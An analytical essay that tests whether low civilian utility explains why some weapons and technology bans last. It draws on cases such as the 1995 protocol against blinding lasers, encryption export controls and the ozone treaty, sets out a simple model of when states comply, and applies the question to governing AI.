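# Low Civilian Utility as an Explanation of Successful Weapons and Technology Bans

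## What the claim says and what would count against it

Low civilian utility is one proposed explanation of why some bans on weapons and technologies last while others collapse. On this account, states can give up a weapon or technology when few people outside the armed forces have a use for it, but not when businesses and ordinary people depend on it. Two cases from the 1990s make this plausible. In October 1995 states adopted a protocol against laser weapons built to blind people, which hardly any civilian wants, and there is no record of any state using one in war since. In the same decade the United States government used export controls to slow the spread of strong encryption, the mathematical scrambling that keeps messages and payments private. Almost everyone who pays for something online needs encryption, and the government relaxed the controls as the technology spread anyway.

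The two cases also differ in ways other than their usefulness to civilians. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that surveys past attempts to rein in technologies, attributes the failure of the encryption controls to the portability of algorithms and computer code and to the growth of trade over the internet. Both would have weakened controls even on software that only spies wanted. The rules differed too, since the laser protocol forbids its parties to use or transfer a weapon, while the American controls restricted sales abroad. Armies also lost little by the laser ban. The legal scholar Crootof (2015), in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, points out that they could keep lasers for aiming and could often get the same result from "dazzlers" that blind only temporarily. The two cases therefore fit the claim, but they fit several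 other explanations about as well.

Low civilian utility and low military value are separate explanations for a successful ban. Civilian utility is the benefit that people outside the military would lose if states banned a thing and they switched to the best permitted substitute. Military value is the advantage a force would lose under the same conditions. Substitutes matter because millions of people may use a chemical every day and still lose almost nothing from a ban if an equally good permitted one costs the same.

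### Kinds of restriction, and what it means for a ban to hold

The word "ban" is used loosely for several kinds of rule. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (May 2023), the defence analysts Lamberth and Scharre sort these rules by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. A ban on use forbids using a weapon in war but may let a state stockpile it. A ban on possession also forbids developing, making and stockpiling the weapon, as the treaties on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions do. A limit on numbers caps how many each side may have, as the New START treaty did for American and Russian nuclear forces. Export controls and other non-proliferation rules are meant to keep a weapon, or the technology behind it, from reaching new owners.

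Civilian utility matters differently for each kind of restriction. A ban on use in war takes nothing directly from civilians, who can keep using the item in peacetime. A ban on possession takes away whatever peaceful use the item had. An export control on a commercial technology mainly affects companies and their foreign customers. So a durable ban on the wartime use of something civilians prize is weak evidence against the claim, but a durable ban on possessing it would be strong evidence.

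A ban held if most of the states able to break it complied over decades. It eroded if parties left it or broke it in growing numbers, and it failed if it never restrained those it addressed. States that could never have built the weapon are excluded because compliance was easy for them. The definition requires only that most states complied because any workable definition has to allow for some cheating. Lamberth and Scharre treat success as a spectrum and note that even the Chemical Weapons Convention has had violators, and Sandberg concludes that none of the bans in his survey was watertight. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty each worked for a long time and then collapsed, so they eroded. The definition applies whether or not the rule is legally binding. Lamberth and Scharre find that legal status has little effect on the outcome, and they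 count informal arrangements such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, which limits missile exports, among the successes.

### Three strengths of the claim

The strictest version of the claim is that a ban holds only if civilians can do without the banned weapon or technology. One clear case of a ban that held even though civilians lost a great deal by it would refute this version.

Some possible counterexamples come from outside arms control. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (April 2023) summarises three. Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has kept even research on it small. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules multiplied the cost of building a plant by about ten. Human challenge trials, in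 which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one for covid until regulators had approved several vaccines. The essay *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* uses American nuclear power to argue that regulation can stop one industry while the rest of society moves on.

These examples weaken the necessity reading for technology in general. They weaken it less for treaties, because most of the examples are national rules or professional norms, and a country that forgoes reactors does not give its rival a weapon by doing so. AI Impacts also raises the doubt that, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public at large, it is unclear whether any one company or ministry stood to gain enough to fight the restriction. That leaves open whether the claim should be about what civilians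 lose or about what an organised group of them could have gained.

The claim could instead be that low civilian utility is *sufficient* for a ban to hold. This would be refuted if capable states broke or abandoned a ban on something with almost no civilian use. The claim seems unlikely to hold without qualification. Civilians have no use for tanks, yet few states would join a treaty banning them. Nuclear warheads also have almost no civilian use, and Lamberth and Scharre attribute the failure of nuclear disarmament to the weapons' unique military value. A defender could reply that low civilian utility is sufficient provided military value is also low, but then it is unclear whether the civilian condition adds anything.

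On the loosest reading, which is probably what most people have in mind, civilian utility matters more than any other factor. No single case can refute this, because the most important factor can still be outweighed in some cases. One could test it by comparing bans on things that had similar military value and were equally easy to monitor, and seeing how much more often they held when the banned thing had little civilian use. One could then compare bans on things with similar civilian utility but different military value or ease of detection. If either of those makes a bigger difference, civilian utility does not matter most, though it may still matter. This test is hard to carry out because states have not banned many things and well-matched cases are scarce.

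Evidence for one reading of the claim does not establish the others. For example, low civilian utility could be necessary for a ban to succeed and still explain almost nothing about which bans succeed. If diplomats seriously consider banning only things civilians can spare, every ban they consider meets the condition, and something else must explain why some held and others did not.

### The banned item and the underlying technology

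What counts as evidence against the claim depends on whether it is about banned items or the technologies behind them. The laser ban forbids only lasers built to blind. Surgeons, surveyors and factories use other lasers, and armies use them to aim and guide weapons. The ban is the claim's best case if the claim is about banned items, but a counterexample if it is about underlying technologies, because the ban held even though civilians could not do without lasers.

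The negotiators distinguished blinding weapons from laser technology in general. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (November 2015), Sweden assured the other delegations in 1994 that it had no intention of denying anyone laser technology, military or civilian, and added that no modern army would accept such a rule. Japan wanted to protect guidance and measurement, the United States wanted to protect targeting and range-finding, and Italy wanted to protect civilian uses as well. The protocol they adopted covers weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and sets no limit on a laser's power. Laser eye surgery later became routine. Similarly, Lamberth and Scharre observe that none of the European arms treaties between 1868 and 1936 tried to stop the spread of the underlying science or technology, such as chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

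This makes the claim hard to test. Every technology includes some item that civilians do not want, and drafters can single it out by specifying its purpose. Civilians have no use for a delivery drone designed to drop grenades, for example. Low civilian utility is then partly a product of good drafting. If successful bans tend to be carefully worded, a researcher who scores the civilian utility of the banned items will find it low in nearly every success, but this will mostly show that competent diplomats write narrow treaties. Narrow wording may also help for reasons unrelated to civilians. Crootof counts it as a separate advantage of the laser ban that states knew exactly which capability they were giving up.

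The explanation is not entirely circular, because wording alone cannot make a rule enforceable. Wallach (2017), in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describes the difficulty for autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once switched on. The difference between a lethal robot and a harmless one may be a few lines of code or a switch, which an inspector would struggle to find and the owner could put back after the visit. Blinding lasers do not have this problem, Wallach notes, because their use is easy to prove afterwards. When violations are as hard to prove as they are for autonomous weapons, a narrow rule restrains nobody, even though it places no burden on civilians. To make the rule effective, states would have to extend it to the underlying technology by inspecting ordinary factories or licensing ordinary products, which would burden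 civilians again.

A fair test therefore estimates what civilians stood to lose from both the rule as adopted and whatever enforcement it needs. The estimates must date from before the outcome was known, or come from a method that would have given the same answer then. Stated this way, the claim is no longer true by definition, and concerns how much civilians would lose under the narrowest rule that other states can check.

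### Two traps in the historical record

Even careful scoring relies on a skewed sample, because governments and campaigners mostly propose bans that look achievable. Lamberth and Scharre compare a ban on all AI to nineteenth-century states declaring "No industrialization", and describe arms control of any sort as the exception among competing states. If negotiators try to ban a widely used technology only when something else favours a ban, such as a cheap substitute or a public scandal, the recorded bans on useful things will have held more often than bans on useful things would in general. Civilian utility will then look less important than it is.

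The bias can also run the other way. Domestic governments often ban things because they are popular, or because an established industry wants a competitor gone. Sandberg's list of less successful attempts includes margarine, file sharing and recreational drugs. A sample full of such cases will exaggerate how much civilian demand undermines bans, because some of those rules had little support beyond a lobby.

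A ban can also appear to work because nobody wants the weapon. The 1977 convention against military weather modification has a nearly clean compliance record, but Sandberg notes that cloud seeding in the Vietnam War was limited and unreliable, and that no one has since made weather modification militarily useful. He thinks overall interest in blinding lasers has been low too, which raises similar doubts about that ban. But Human Rights Watch suggests that stigma from the ban may have helped to keep the lasers out of production. It recalls Red Cross warnings in 1995 that manufacturers were about to produce and export them on a large scale, which, if accurate, would mean that somebody wanted them.

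Pre-emptive bans, which states agree before a weapon has seen wide use, are especially exposed to this trap. In a passage from *Army of None* (2018), reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, Scharre writes that uncertainty about a new weapon's military usefulness can make a ban easier to get. That uncertainty also makes it harder to tell afterwards what the ban achieved.

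One way to avoid this trap is to count only cases in which somebody had a reason to go ahead. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* does this by collecting cases where an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others. For weapons, the equivalent evidence would be budgets, prototypes and sales brochures from before the ban. Without such evidence, a clean record is weak evidence about the role of either civilian utility or the treaty.

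### Who has relied on the claim

Few writers claim that low civilian utility alone explains successful bans. Sandberg, writing in 2022 or later, comes closest. He holds that bans can work when nobody or only a few want the technology, and that they tend to fail when there are strong incentives to get it. He thinks restrictions on human reproductive cloning succeeded simply because demand was so low. But he counts demand from generals as well as civilians, and he lists two other conditions. One is that the technology needs large, visible infrastructure or has an obvious use, and the other is that a single authority decides and enforces. He does not say whether any one of the three is enough.

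Specialists in weapons law and arms control have mostly explained successful bans by factors other than low civilian utility. Crootof merged her own historical list of what makes weapons bans succeed with a similar list by Sean Watts. The resulting twelve factors include an ineffective weapon, an alternative means to the same military end, unnecessary suffering and violations that others can identify, but not usefulness to civilians. In Lamberth and Scharre's account, states weigh a weapon's military value against its horribleness. They discuss the civilian economy only later, as a reason why AI in particular will be hard to control.

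The claim has been used mostly in the debate on AI. Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that a treaty against autonomous weapons would ban only the weapons and would not restrict self-driving cars, just as the protocol on blinding lasers had not restricted other lasers. Two years later Wallach, who supports a ban, conceded that people could assemble such weapons from civilian technology, so nobody could effectively stop their spread. Lamberth and Scharre called a total ban on military AI unworkable in 2023 but thought bans on particular applications possible. Lena Trabucco, who writes on law and military AI for the Hoover Institution, likewise thinks that dual use, where a technology has both civilian and military applications, makes categorical bans difficult. But she expects efforts at a ban to collapse when a technology becomes central to military power, which is the rival explanation.

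The leading AI companies have since given the same mixture of reasons. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called the idea of stopping AI "fundamentally untenable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*, citing AI's economic and military value and the lack of any real means of enforcement. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, quotes the company's report of 4 June. In it, Anthropic says it would welcome a slowdown if one were possible but expects difficulties because training runs are easy to hide, their inputs are general purpose and the incentive to defect is enormous. Only the point about inputs concerns civilian use.

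Amodei allows one narrow exception, the use of AI to make biological weapons, and cites the existing treaties against such weapons as precedent. His reason is that even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks. This reason is about what states fear and would hold however much civilians stood to lose from a ban, so it does not support the claim, although the exception itself seems to fit because releasing a plague has no civilian use.

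## Theory: why civilian benefits might decide a ban, and what else might

If bans on useful things fail more often than bans on things civilians can easily do without, there are several possible reasons. People would lose income and welfare, and industries would lobby against the ban. Cheats could disguise banned work as peaceful work, and inspections meant to catch them could expose trade secrets. A good substitute greatly reduces the losses and the lobbying, but does much less to make cheating easier to detect or to protect trade secrets during inspections.

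### How civilian uses get in the way

The most obvious problem with banning something useful is that it makes people poorer. Benedick (2005), who had negotiated the ozone treaty for the United States, told the Senate that billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs had depended on halons, which put out fires, and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that thin the ozone layer. The economic loss from such a ban recurs every year, even in peacetime and even if no rival cheats, whereas giving up a weapon mostly hurts a state in a war that may never come. This is probably the best reason to expect civilian utility to weigh more than military value, although a state that loses a war can lose everything.

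Lobbying against a ban depends on who would lose from it as well as how much they would lose. According to Benedick, the European Community relied largely on data and arguments from a few big producers when it opposed controls on CFCs. These producers, including Britain's ICI and Germany's Hoechst, wanted to keep their market and delay the cost of switching. A few companies with a lot to lose can organise more easily than millions of people who would each lose a little. So a government may resist a ban that would cause civilians small losses in total, and accept one that would cause them larger losses but has no organised opponents.

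Peaceful work can also hide forbidden work. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so owning one does not show whether its owner intends to make bombs. If civilians had no use for enriched uranium, any enrichment plant would be evidence of a weapons programme.

Inspectors can check whether civilian factories are making banned weapons, but they can also learn trade secrets while they are there. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) gives the example of a treaty limiting armed drones. An inspector checking that a civilian factory makes no armed drones might learn how the company designs its power systems, and a hostile government could pass that on to its own manufacturers. During the negotiations on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspection to protect secrets of this kind.

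The Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, shows how much substitutes matter, because it covered both CFCs, which had good substitutes, and methyl bromide, which did not. The American company DuPont had a quarter of the CFC market in the late 1970s, and in 1980 it patented a process for making the leading alternative, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth. The sociologist Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, argues that the chemical industry accepted the treaty only when it was fairly clear that profitable alternatives were on the way. American growers, who used methyl bromide on strawberries and tomatoes, fought to keep it. The United States threatened in 2003 to leave the treaty, and exemptions allowed use of the chemical to continue well past the 2005 deadline. The test for these exemptions was also looser, since a CFC use had to be necessary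 for society to function, while the methyl bromide test looked at market conditions for individual users. Substitutes were not the only difference, since American campaigners had also pushed much harder against CFCs.

A substitute does less to make hiding harder or inspection easier, because a factory that makes the permitted product may be just as able to make the banned one. But if civilians stop using the banned item completely, anyone still making it has no innocent explanation, and inspectors need only look for the item itself.

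### What armies lose

Most specialists would look first at a weapon's military value to explain a ban. Royse, writing in 1928 about the bans agreed at The Hague, noted that the delegates had kept high-explosive shells, mines and torpedoes while condemning inefficient bullets and useless balloons. He concluded that states restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". If this is right, civilian utility does not determine which weapons states restrict.

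Crootof (2015) quotes this rule in a law-review article published some months before her piece on blinding lasers, and thinks later practice only partly supports it. Many writers credit the relative success of the bans on chemical and biological weapons to how little use powerful states had for them. But she points out that chemical weapons have also been useful in many situations, and the ban on them is still one of the more effective ones. Her second exception is the landmine treaty. The United States had long insisted that anti-personnel mines were useful, yet in 2014 it committed to stop producing and acquiring the banned kinds. This is weaker evidence, since the United States had not joined the treaty.

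Crootof finds that most failed bans covered weapons that were extremely effective and did a job nothing else could do at the time. The lack of a substitute matters because even a devastating weapon may be easy to give up if another does nearly as well.

Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, also thinks effectiveness may matter most, and divides it in two. Some weapons give access to enemies that nothing else can reach. Flamethrowers and other incendiaries get at defenders inside fortifications, which helps to explain why they remain lawful against soldiers despite the suffering they cause. Others can win a war outright, as nuclear weapons seemed to do in 1945. His other five criteria are:

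- novelty, where the record is mixed, since states accepted early limits on gas but resisted early limits on submarines;
- deployment, because armies rarely give up what they have already fielded widely;
- medical compatibility, because states will more readily ban a weapon whose wounds field hospitals cannot treat, such as one that leaves fragments X-rays cannot detect;
- disruptiveness, because attempts by dominant powers to outlaw whatever threatens their dominance have nearly always failed;
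- notoriety, which campaigners can build up over years.

Crootof's own list has eight factors that make states more likely to ban a weapon and keep to the ban: the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, it is inherently indiscriminate, it is ineffective, other means would achieve the same objective, the ban is clear and narrow, earlier rules covered something similar, the public is engaged, and enough states are committed. She gives the first little weight because advocates of nearly every modern ban have said this of the weapon. She also considers public engagement far from decisive, as decades of campaigning against nuclear weapons show. She calls commitment by states the best indicator, but it is so close to being the outcome that it explains rather little.

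Civilian uses appear in this list only as a question of how a ban is worded. One of Crootof's examples of narrow wording is the Biological Weapons Convention, which exempts agents justified for protective or other peaceful purposes. On this view, negotiators can accommodate civilian needs by wording a ban narrowly.

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) sorts the factors into desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its horribleness, which includes the harm it does to civilians and to stability as well as the injuries it causes. Feasibility depends on whether states are clear about what they have agreed, can comply in practice and can check on each other, and on how many of them have to take part. A ban has the best chance when it is both desirable and feasible, and both can change as the technology does.

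They also argue against the claim about civilian utility. They say early twentieth-century limits on aircraft and submarines broke down because of how navies and air forces came to use them in war, and that those rules did not need limits on civilian use to succeed. This is a fair point about rules on wartime use, but it is weaker evidence about bans on possession. Elsewhere in the paper, they give dual use a different role from those above. A technology with a civilian market spreads widely, so more states have to join an agreement for it to work.

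The weakness of all these lists is that they don't weight their factors. Crootof says hers does not discuss their relative importance, and Watts concedes that political, cultural or religious considerations may outweigh anything about the weapon itself. With a dozen criteria and only a few dozen bans, almost any outcome fits some of the criteria. When Watts (2016) applied his criteria to autonomous weapons in *Autonomous weapons*, he found mixed signs and had to judge that the signs of resistance to regulation prevailed.

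### Detecting cheating without giving away secrets

Another group of theories centres on verification. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) tries to explain why two states in an arms race seldom agree to limit their weapons, when they could usually reach the same balance by agreement and save money. Fear of cheating is not a full explanation, because a state could let inspectors in and prove that it was complying. Coe and Vaynman argue that the information that reassures a rival may also help it to attack. In their account, Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War, even though it had nothing to hide, because it expected the United States to use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits on Germany without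 inspections.

This trade-off can arise even when a weapon has no civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe explain when civilian uses make it worse. They observe that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian application, so dual use alone cannot explain why agreements fail. They look instead at two properties of a technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell the military form of a technology from the civilian form. It depends on how different the two look, how similarly they are built and deployed, and how quickly one could be converted into the other. A battleship has guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, but a net for clearing debris out of orbit looks much like a weapon for capturing satellites. When distinguishability is low, rivals must inspect more closely to detect cheating.

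Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It tends to be high when a technology does many jobs and is cheap to adopt, and it can be high in one sector but low in the other. For example, armies use artillery widely, but civilians use it for little besides avalanche control. High integration makes inspections more dangerous for the inspected country, because an inspector who examines one item learns about many others that share its parts, factories or bases.

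Putting the two properties together gives four zones.

Agreement is most likely where a technology's military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart and it has few uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that long-range missiles met both conditions from about 1970. In 1964 the United States had proposed a freeze on them, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. The Americans asked to inspect both kinds of site, and the Soviets refused. By the end of the decade the missiles were going into hardened silos, while space rockets grew larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in the 1970s. Other scholars attribute the agreement to better satellites and the rough equality of the two arsenals. Vaynman and Volpe reply that, in the 1971 American intelligence estimate, analysts attributed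 their greater confidence to differences between the missiles and the space rockets themselves.

When a technology's civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, states can often still solve the problem of detecting violations if the technology has few uses. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, because a civilian plant can make material for a bomb. States could accept these inspections because nuclear sites are isolated from the rest of their armed forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their worry was limited to nuclear technology.

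When a technology is easy to distinguish and has many uses, cheating is fairly visible but inspections are risky, so states limit inspections or do without them. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited warships without providing for inspections, and each side watched the other's shipyards.

A ban has the worst prospects when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". States need close inspection to detect cheating, but it would reveal too much about their other activities for them to allow it. Their main example is weapons against satellites, which the superpowers tried and failed to limit in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle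 among the banned systems. The Americans regarded it as civilian but could not find a way to prove that it was harmless. Satellites were also widely used by then, including for ordinary military operations, shipping and surveying. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, because systems built for other missions could attack satellites, and that inspections might disclose too much about American military and civilian activity in space.

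This theory only partly supports the claim about civilian utility. It concerns hiding and inspection, and leaves out lost income and lobbying. It looks at how far civilian activity resembles and surrounds military activity, not at how much civilians would miss the technology. Nuclear power, for example, can be worth a great deal to a country and still count as a niche technology. Vaynman and Volpe also assume that governments care most about military secrets, with economic power close behind, so a technology can fall in the dead zone largely because armies use it everywhere. They check their predictions against a data set of weapons technologies, but the predictions hold other things equal, so they don't claim that technology alone decides the outcome.

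### A simple model

The competing explanations fit into one inequality. A state goes on complying with a ban while

p·R + S ≥ m + c

The right side of the inequality is what the state gives up by complying, namely the military value, m, and civilian utility, c, of the banned thing. The left side is what it would lose by breaking the ban. R is the value the state places on its rivals' restraint and p is the probability that they are complying, so p·R is the expected value of their restraint. S is the penalty the state expects from being caught, such as sanctions or disgrace, and it shrinks as cheating becomes easier to hide. The inequality assumes that rivals respond to a breach by breaking the ban too. That fits Scharre and Lamberth's view that fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime more than law does.

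The numbers in the table are invented and the units are arbitrary. In all three cases R is 50, p is 0.8 and S is 10, so the left side comes to 50.

| Case | Military value (m) | Civilian utility (c) | m + c | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses much | 15 | 1 | 16 | The ban holds |
| A threat raises military value | 60 | 1 | 61 | The state leaves |
| Civilian use grows | 15 | 5, rising to 40 | 20, rising to 55 | The control collapses |

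In the first case the ban can hold despite a lot of distrust. Even if the chance that rivals comply fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the left side would be 20, still more than 16.

In the second case the state leaves the treaty even though civilians still have no use for the weapon. Its departure can lead others to leave. Suppose a neighbour has a military value of 30 and a civilian utility of 1. It stays while the left side is 50, but if the first departure cuts its estimate of p to 0.4, the left side drops to 30 and it leaves too. Whether the first state leaves depends on the threat it faces. If it fears the rival's own stock of the banned weapon, R rises along with m. With R at 80 the left side would be 74, and the state would stay. The danger is greatest when a state wants the banned weapon against some other threat, such as a larger army.

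In the third case, suppose civilian utility starts at 5 and doubles every five years. The total on the right rises from 20 to 25 after five years, 35 after ten, and 55 after fifteen, when the control collapses. If the growing trade also makes cheating easier to hide, the collapse comes sooner. For example, if p has fallen to 0.6 and S to 4 by the tenth year, the left side is 34, already less than the 35 on the right. A substitute that gave civilians nine-tenths of the benefit could rescue the control. If it appeared in the fifteenth year, c would fall from 40 to 4.

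Military value and civilian utility count equally in this arithmetic, so it gives no general reason to think one matters more. Low civilian utility is not sufficient for a ban to hold, as the second case shows, and it is not necessary, because a ban with m at 15 and c at 30 would still hold. Civilian utility could be the most important factor in the historical record if it varied more between bans than the other terms did. It could also matter more than its size suggests, because it can lower p and S as well as raise the right side.

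The argument depends heavily on the assumption that rivals will notice a breach. If a state can cheat unseen, it gets the weapon and keeps the benefit of its rivals' restraint. Then p·R drops out and only S is left to deter it. If cheating in the first case, the easiest of the three, is so well hidden that S is 2, the state compares 2 with 16 and cheats, although civilians have almost nothing at stake.

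Coe and Vaynman's mathematical model deals with this more carefully. One state may arm in secret while the other watches, and an agreement saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state that might arm keeps the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]·G ≥ λ·W − k

Here G is the most the other side can offer as a reward for complying, W is what the state would gain from having the new arms, k is the cost of trying to get them, λ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an unsuccessful attempt. The term in square brackets is the chance that the cheating is discovered, because a successful attempt reveals itself and spies may find an unsuccessful one. With λ at 0.1 and τ at 0.3, this chance is 0.37. If inspections raised τ to 0.8, it would be 0.82. But inspections can also weaken the inspected state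 in a war, and if they weaken it too much, it will refuse them. When no level of access is both revealing enough and safe enough, no agreement is possible.

### Five questions to ask of any ban

Some scholars would object to reducing a government's decision to a sum of costs and benefits. Sunstein (2011), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the United States' decisions to join the ozone treaty and reject the Kyoto Protocol on climate change to the costs and benefits it perceived in each. Daniel Magraw, replying to him, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable and thinks that governments may act on other considerations. Domestic politics can matter too. Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as New Books Network summarises it, argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. This could happen without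 any change in the weapon itself.

Theory also cannot say how large any of the terms are in real cases, or whether they move independently. Engines, aircraft and computers are valuable to armies for much the same reasons that they are valuable to civilians. If that is typical, bans on useful things will tend to fail whichever kind of value is responsible, and only the matched comparisons described earlier could show which it is. Making them means asking the same questions of every ban:

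1. What would civilians lose, allowing for substitutes? Interested parties tend to exaggerate this. Before the ozone treaty, Benedick recalls, governments in Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union maintained that alternatives to CFCs did not exist, cost too much or would not work.

2. Can words separate the banned item from its useful neighbours? If they cannot, the ban has to cover the neighbours too, or leave a gap.

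3. What would armed forces lose, on the same basis? The answer should allow for a worsening threat, since a weapon that seems dispensable in peacetime may not seem so later.

4. Do violations show, and can rivals see them without learning things that the inspected state needs to hide? On the first point, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons are opposites, for the reasons given earlier.

5. Can outsiders supply the thing? If states that have not joined, or companies and individuals beyond the reach of those that have, can make and sell it, then members bear the cost of the ban without getting much restraint in return. Crootof doubts that anyone could call a ban successful if most of the world ratified it but the producers and users of the weapon did not. A large civilian market makes this worse, because it increases the number of possible suppliers.

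## The ban on blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers is the best evidence for the claim that low civilian utility explains successful bans. But in campaigners' detailed accounts of how the ban came about, governments argued mostly about soldiers.

Even a low-energy laser can blind a person, because the eye focuses the beam onto a tiny spot on the retina, making it about 100,000 times more intense. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), which urged governments to adopt the ban, no medical treatment reverses the damage, and goggles protect only against the wavelengths they were designed to block.

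### From the first drafts to the Pentagon's reversal

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland submitted a draft resolution to the International Conference of the Red Cross that would have declared the use of lasers against people illegal because it causes unnecessary suffering. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls that a few states with an interest in such weapons opposed the draft, while most others thought the weapons were science fiction. She followed the negotiations from inside as deputy head of the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). The conference adopted only a general appeal for care in developing new weapons, and Sweden met the same indifference when it raised the matter at the United Nations.

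The ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. One compared blindness with other battle injuries, because opponents of a new rule argued that being blinded was better than being killed. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law forbade blinding, but most participants favoured adding a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty to which states can attach rules on particular weapons.

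The chance to do so came from the campaign against landmines. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the convention, mainly to tighten its rules on mines, and Sweden pressed until the plans left room for new protocols as well. In August 1994 twelve of the thirteen countries that spoke on the subject supported a ban on blinding with lasers. Many of them insisted that the ban still allow rangefinders, which measure the distance to a target, and designators, which mark a target for a guided weapon. By January 1995 the number of supporters had reached 25, and only the United States opposed any protocol. Its opposition mattered because the review conference was likely to require consensus.

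Meanwhile, campaigners tried to build public support. In 1994 the ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, and the World Medical Association and groups of blind people and veterans joined its call for a ban. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, and 51 members of Congress then wrote to the Secretary of Defense in support of a ban.

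Two weapons that had come close to the market made the problem harder to dismiss:

- **The Chinese ZM-87.** The state arms company Norinco showed this "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines in the spring of 1995. It weighed about 73 pounds with its tripod. Norinco's specifications gave it a range of two to three kilometres for injuring the naked eye and up to ten for temporary flash blindness.
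- **The American Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS).** This weapon was mounted on a rifle, and the US Army said it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet. On 31 August 1995 the government signed a $16.8 million contract for fifty of them, the first step in a plan to buy about 2,500.

One day after the government signed the LCMS contract, Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness and would support negotiations for a ban. Human Rights Watch suspected that he had chosen his words to protect the LCMS, which the Army described as a weapon against optical sights and sensors. An Army legal memorandum had argued in 1994 that even a ban on weapons intended solely to blind would not affect the LCMS. But on 5 October the Pentagon decided that the programme did not fit the new policy and ordered the Army to end it.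 Negotiators at the review conference in Vienna finished the protocol's text the same day, and the conference adopted it on 13 October, by which time the talks on landmines had broken down.

China had said little before the conference but welcomed the protocol at its close. According to Doswald-Beck, there were indications by mid-1996 that Norinco had withdrawn its laser from the market, and she knew of no similar programme elsewhere. The US Army had taken two older systems, Stingray and Dazer, to the Gulf War in 1991 but did not use them, and it later dismantled the two Stingrays. Two other American systems, Outrider and Cobra, had reached the prototype stage.

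### What the protocol forbids and what it leaves free

Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans states from using laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind people who are looking with the naked eye or through glasses or contact lenses. The ban applies even if blinding is only one of a weapon's combat functions. States also may not transfer such weapons to anyone.

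Much of the argument in Vienna was over the word "specifically". France took it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. Britain preferred "primarily". The American delegation said the rule would cover a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions, and the ICRC persuaded the delegates to write this into the text. However, the ban still depends on what the designers intended. Nobody proposed a technical description of the forbidden weapon, and the ICRC thought drafting one would delay the protocol considerably.

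Rangefinders and target designators remain lawful, even though they can blind. Human Rights Watch describes a German teenager who was watching an American tank on manoeuvres from about 25 metres away when its laser damaged both his eyes. Article 3 excludes blinding from the ban when it is a side effect of legitimate military use, and Article 2 requires states only to take feasible precautions, such as training their soldiers. Britain had complained that an earlier draft, which banned using blinding beams against eyesight, would force it to restrict ordinary lasers and make its other weapons less accurate.

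Lasers used against cameras and sensors are also lawful. The text is less clear about lasers aimed at binoculars, because the beam leaves the binoculars intact and blinds the person holding them. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding could hardly count as a side effect. But the United States had asked for the phrase "unenhanced vision" to keep weapons against optical systems out of the ban, and a weapon designed to injure only people using binoculars seems to fall outside Article 1.

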